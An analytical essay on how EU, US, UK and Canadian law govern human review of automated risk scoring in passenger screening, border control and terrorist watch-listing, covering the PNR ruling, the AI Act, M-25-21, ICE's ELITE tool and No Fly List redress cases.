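The court's reasoning covers more systems than its ban does. The court was concerned that the opacity of such technology could deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court. But a large neural network is just as hard to explain after its developers stop changing it. A government could therefore use a frozen model without violating the wording of the ban, though a judge might still stop it based on the court's reasoning.

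The criteria must be specific and include facts that count in a passenger's favour as well as against. The court also held that the directive's ban on discrimination covers indirect discrimination, such as using a home address as a proxy for religion or ethnic origin. Officials must regularly check that the criteria are still necessary.

When the software finds a match, an official at the national unit has to examine it individually. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 2/2025 on the implementation of the PNR Directive* (2025) explains that the unit may pass the match on only if the official finds something that supports a reasonable suspicion of terrorism or serious crime. Governments must give officials "clear and precise rules" for this review. The official's finding takes precedence over the software's result.

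The court acknowledged the large number of false positives and held that the system's suitability depends essentially on how well this human check works. Thönnes and Vavoula object that the court said little about what the check should involve. It left the rules to each member state, did not say how many false positives would be too many, and never dealt with the low base rate that causes them. Thönnes and Vavoula doubt that officials who face thousands of false matches can engage with each one properly, and they also warn of selective adherence.

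An official could glance at the software's answer, spend ten seconds on the file and claim to have reviewed it. But the reasonable-suspicion standard still limits what the official may decide, because merely agreeing with the software does not meet it. In Germany, reviewers reject more than half of their cases, so the check there is more than a formality.

Under the ruling, an authority need not reveal the criteria while it is still handling a case, but it must make sure that the passenger can understand how the criteria and the programs work, so that she can make an informed choice about whether to sue. If she sues, the judge must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria. The passenger must be able to examine them too, unless state security is at stake. The European Data Protection Board says the duty to explain also covers the reviewers' own criteria.

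Under these rules, Yekaterina Orlova might learn that a unit screens bookings for certain patterns and that an official then looks for an innocent explanation, but she might not learn that one of the patterns is a one-way ticket bought on the day of departure. She would first have to find out that the software had flagged her.

Police who later want a passenger's stored records generally need approval from a court or an independent authority. The board says an independent officer inside the same agency is not enough. In March 2025, almost three years after the ruling, it also found a "substantial lack of implementation efforts" across the member states. Passengers are therefore entitled to protections under the ruling that most units do not fully provide.

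### When a score counts as the decision

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and prosecutors, prohibits decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A government can make an exception by law, but it must provide safeguards, including the right to obtain human intervention.

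Much depends on the word "solely". Suppose a border officer refuses everyone whose risk score is above 80 and looks at nothing else. A person signed each refusal, so the agency could say the software only gave advice.

The EU's top court rejected a similar argument in a case about credit. A lender had refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a poor score. SCHUFA said it only provided information and its customers made the decisions. In December 2023 the court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to *Who is making the automated decisions*, an article by the law firm Bristows, the court interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would have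 had no duty to.

By the same logic, a central unit that scores travellers would be making decisions about them if border officers nearly always followed its scores. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* explains that the ruling interprets Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation. That regulation does not govern police work, but Article 11 uses similar language, so courts may well read it the same way. Even then, a government could authorise the scoring by law if it added the safeguards.

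A traveller who relied on this argument would also need evidence that officers draw strongly on the score. A sudden shift in officers' decisions after a software change, like the one at ICE in 2017, would be much better evidence than a high acceptance rate, which would not be enough. Few travellers could obtain the records that show such a shift, so courts may have to order agencies to produce them.

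### The AI Act's rules for overseers

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates both how developers build AI systems and how agencies use them. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing whether someone who wants to enter the EU is a security risk, helping officials examine visa and asylum applications, and assessing how likely a person is to commit a crime.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Because these requirements cover only what overseers are able to do, an agency could meet them with reviewers who are free to override the software but do so badly. This is Green's main objection to such policies.

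The article is stricter about biometric identification from a distance, such as using cameras to search a station for faces on a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This rule does not cover the one-to-one check at a passport gate.

The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Most watch-list searches take place in those fields, so a government could exempt the agencies that use the technology most. The word "separately" also does not clearly prevent the second person from seeing the first one's answer.

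These duties were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. A related ban, in force since February 2025, prohibits using AI to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. Software may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a criminal activity, so a model that helped detectives assess a man who had bought detonators could be lawful.

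The largest gap is national security, because the AI Act does not cover systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These rules apply to a terrorism model used by border police, but not to the same model if an intelligence service runs it only for its own work. The Law Enforcement Directive has a similar limit, because national security lies outside EU law. The passenger-data ruling covers some terrorism cases only because the EU has a directive on that programme.

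### What the White House cancelled

For about 20 months, the United States had detailed rules for the area that the AI Act leaves out. In October 2024 the Biden administration published the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which covered AI in national security systems, the government's most sensitive computer systems. It presumed that an AI use was "high-impact" if it controlled or significantly influenced whether someone was classified as a known or suspected terrorist, an insider threat or another national security threat. The presumption applied only if the classification informed decisions that could affect, for example, the person's liberty, job or ability to enter the country.

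The framework also banned some uses completely. Agencies could not let AI make the final decision on anyone's immigration classification or admission to the country, or use it to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as freedom of assembly.

For high-impact uses, an agency had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives and test it in realistic conditions. The agency also had to train operators in how the system was likely to fail, develop ways to reduce automation bias, and make someone clearly accountable for the decisions. Federal employees had extra protection. If AI had informed an adverse decision about an employee's access to classified information, for example, the agency had to say so and, where practicable, have a person reconsider a disputed decision.

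These rules were weaker than they sound. An agency's chief AI officer could waive any required practice for a renewable period of up to a year if following it would unacceptably impede critical operations. Agencies had 180 days to start following the practices, so the deadline fell in April 2025, after the administration had changed. The framework also gave nobody a right to sue, so a person wrongly classified as a terrorist with the help of software could not have enforced it.

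On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded the Biden memorandum behind the framework along with its "associated guidance". NSPM-11 also ordered the budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems to issue a new policy on governing AI in these systems within 90 days, by 3 September. The government does not appear to have published the policy by early December, although it could have issued one without announcing it.

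In the memorandum, the administration mainly argues that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier governments slowed the adoption of AI while rivals used it with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), adds that the old memorandum imposed "ideological mandates" and made agencies dependent on single suppliers. The new memorandum still forbids unlawful surveillance and the use of AI to censor speech, and it holds commanders and agency heads accountable for following the law.

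The privacy group EPIC replies that the memorandum gives agencies almost no instructions on how to do this. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) contrasts the memorandum with the old framework, which listed banned uses and required practices. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the country have constitutional rights too. This matters because much threat assessment concerns immigrants and foreign visitors.

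Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz, see less of a break with the past. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, and Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper on the aircraft experiments, worked at the Pentagon. In separate essays published together as *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, both find merit in the memo's emphasis on accountability. Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the policy itself, but asks whether anyone will trust this White House to carry it out. Nguyen wants Congress to write the main safeguards into law.

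EPIC's objection matters more to an analyst reviewing an alert. Continuing to hold an agency head accountable gives someone a reason to prevent abuses, but it doesn't specify what the analyst should check or require the agency to test whether its reviewers catch errors. Nguyen's proposal would solve a different problem, since Congress could stop the rules from changing with each president.

### The "principal basis" test and ELITE

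A different policy, memorandum M-25-21, covers most other federal AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued it in April 2025. Under the memo, AI is high-impact if its output "serves as a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. When appropriate, people the system affects should also have access to timely human review and a chance to appeal.

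The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including risk assessments of individuals in law enforcement and of foreigners who want to enter the country. An official can rebut this presumption by explaining in writing that the output is not a principal basis for any such decision. But a use can be high-impact under the memorandum with or without human oversight, so an agency can't avoid the classification just by having a person review the output.

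Intelligence agencies don't have to follow these practices. One of those agencies, the National Counterterrorism Center, helps review nominations to the terrorist watch list. Now that the 2024 framework is gone, neither set of published practices binds the Center's use of AI in that work.

ICE's use of ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification and Targeting for Enforcement), a tool supplied by Palantir, shows how much depends on the words "principal basis". DHS AI Explorer's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting*, which reproduces the department's own description, explains that addresses are often hard to find in criminal records and warrants. The software extracts them and adds them to leads for deportation officers. It does not judge whether anyone is dangerous, but the "principal basis" test also applies to tools that do. DHS classified ELITE as "presumed high-impact but determined not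 high-impact".

There is a reasonable case for that classification. An address does not authorise an arrest, and an officer could have found the same address by reading the file. If every tool that influenced a case counted as high-impact, agencies would have to write impact assessments for search engines, and officials would have less time to examine the tools that matter. DHS reasoned similarly about a database that helps officers screen visa applications. It said the output was not a principal basis for any decision and that the tool served as an advanced search function.

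The argument for the opposite view depends on which decision is at issue. The extracted address has little to do with whether a man may be deported, but it may be almost the only reason officers knock on a particular door. If the software takes an old address from a warrant, the family now living there will face the officers. The news outlet 404 Media reported in January 2026 that ELITE also shows potential targets on a map and scores how likely each address is to be current. Officers who start with the highest scores let the software influence whom they find. An agency that asks only whether the tool decides who is deportable will miss both effects.

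ELITE was one of many such cases. In January 2026, FedScoop counted 51 active DHS uses classified as high-impact and 46 that the department had presumed to be high-impact but then decided were not. Many of the 46 belonged to ICE and Customs and Border Protection.

DHS revised some of these classifications in July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers, gave no reason and deleted its earlier answers about safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, complained that when DHS decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner". He welcomed DHS's decision to move a TSA screening tool into the high-impact category. DHS said an appeal process was "not applicable" to that tool, although Bowman thought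 it could lead to someone being stopped from travelling.

OMB had told agencies to adopt the required practices by 3 April 2026 or stop using the system, but DHS did not publish its account until July. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of transparency.

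The test is defensible, since some tools only help officials search. Its weakness is that the agency that wants to use a tool also decides whether the test applies to it. If agencies published a reason for every downgrade, as DHS did for the visa database, outsiders could at least dispute the decision.

### Britain and Canada

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far profiling led to the decision. The Act does not specify what a reviewer must do for the involvement to be meaningful, but ministers can add detail through regulations.

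The same Act makes automated decisions easier to introduce. Organisations may now make most automated decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Police can withhold these safeguards for reasons such as national security, but someone must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect could therefore receive a human review without knowing about the decision or the review.

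A Canadian directive sets the human role according to the stakes. Before a department automates a decision about members of the public, or has software recommend one, it must answer a published questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. Software may decide alone at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher ones. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) describes the directive as more rigorous than American practice because departments must explain risks and benefits and consult certain stakeholders from the start. It suggests that Canada also invite public comments and require departments to answer them.

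The European, British and American tests can give different answers for the same software. The table applies each test's wording to three invented arrangements. No court has ruled on these examples, so the answers are only the most natural readings of the wording.

| Test | Officer refuses everyone above a set score | Officer interviews the traveller and also sees the score | Software ranks tips and nobody reads the lowest |
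|---|---|---|---|
| EU: does the decision draw strongly on the score? | Yes | Probably not | Unclear |
| UK: was there no meaningful human involvement? | Yes | No | Unclear |
| US framework of 2024, now rescinded: did AI significantly influence the classification? | Yes | Probably | Possibly |
| US memorandum M-25-21: was the output a principal basis? | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |

An officer who follows the score blindly would fail all four tests, provided someone can prove it. The tests work poorly for triage because they mainly protect the person being assessed. If analysts never read a genuine warning about an attacker, the attacker has no reason to complain, and the future victims do not know the warning existed.

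### What a listed person can find out

A person on the American watch list has few ways to learn why. For years, the redress programme at the Department of Homeland Security would not even tell people who had been denied boarding whether they were on the No Fly List. In 2014 Anna Brown, a federal judge in Oregon, ruled that this process denied thirteen plaintiffs a fair chance to challenge their listing. The government introduced a new procedure the following year.

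Under that procedure, a US citizen or permanent resident who cannot board a flight because of the No Fly List can apply to DHS and learn whether she is on it. If she is, she can ask for the reasons. DHS gives her an unclassified summary if it believes this won't harm national security or law enforcement, but the summary may leave out some or all of the reasons. She can reply in writing with her own evidence. The head of the TSA then makes a final decision, which she can challenge in a federal appeals court. She cannot question the officials or informants behind the listing at a hearing. The appeals court that upheld the listing procedures in 2019 accepted these limits.

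Foreigners on the No Fly List, and people of any nationality on the Selectee List or other parts of the watch list, get only a letter that neither confirms nor denies their status. Someone like Orlova, whom screeners confused with a listed woman, gets a similar letter and a redress number to enter when she books flights. If her trouble stops, she can guess that the correction worked.

The government's reason for secrecy is that a terrorist group could otherwise have its members apply and learn which of them officials had noticed. This is a strong reason not to answer people who have never had trouble, but a much weaker one for someone an airline has already refused to carry, since she already knows from the refusal most of what she would learn from the letter. The case for secrecy about the Selectee List falls in between, because repeated searches suggest that a traveller is on it but do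 not prove it.

If a person sues over being on the No Fly List, officials may remove him from it before a judge can examine the case. Yonas Fikre, a US citizen from Oregon, says that FBI agents questioned him about his mosque during a business trip to Sudan. He says they told him he was on the list and offered to help remove him if he became an informant. He refused, and he sued in 2013. In 2016 the government took him off the list and argued that he had nothing left to sue about. An official declared that the government would not list him again "based on the currently available information".

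In March 2024, the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the lawsuit to continue in *FBI v. Fikre*. To end it, the government had to show that it could not reasonably be expected to repeat the conduct Fikre complained of. The declaration did not show this, because it left open whether officials might list him again for doing the same things in future, such as attending a particular mosque. The court assumed Fikre's account was true for this purpose and did not decide whether the original listing was lawful. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, added that the government might be able to meet the standard without revealing classified information.

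The ruling therefore gave Fikre no right to learn why officials had listed him, but it makes it harder for them to end a lawsuit by removing someone from the list. Letting a lawsuit continue can also reveal mistakes. The mistake on Rahinah Ibrahim's nomination form was discovered only because her case lasted long enough for lawyers to question the agent who had filled it in.
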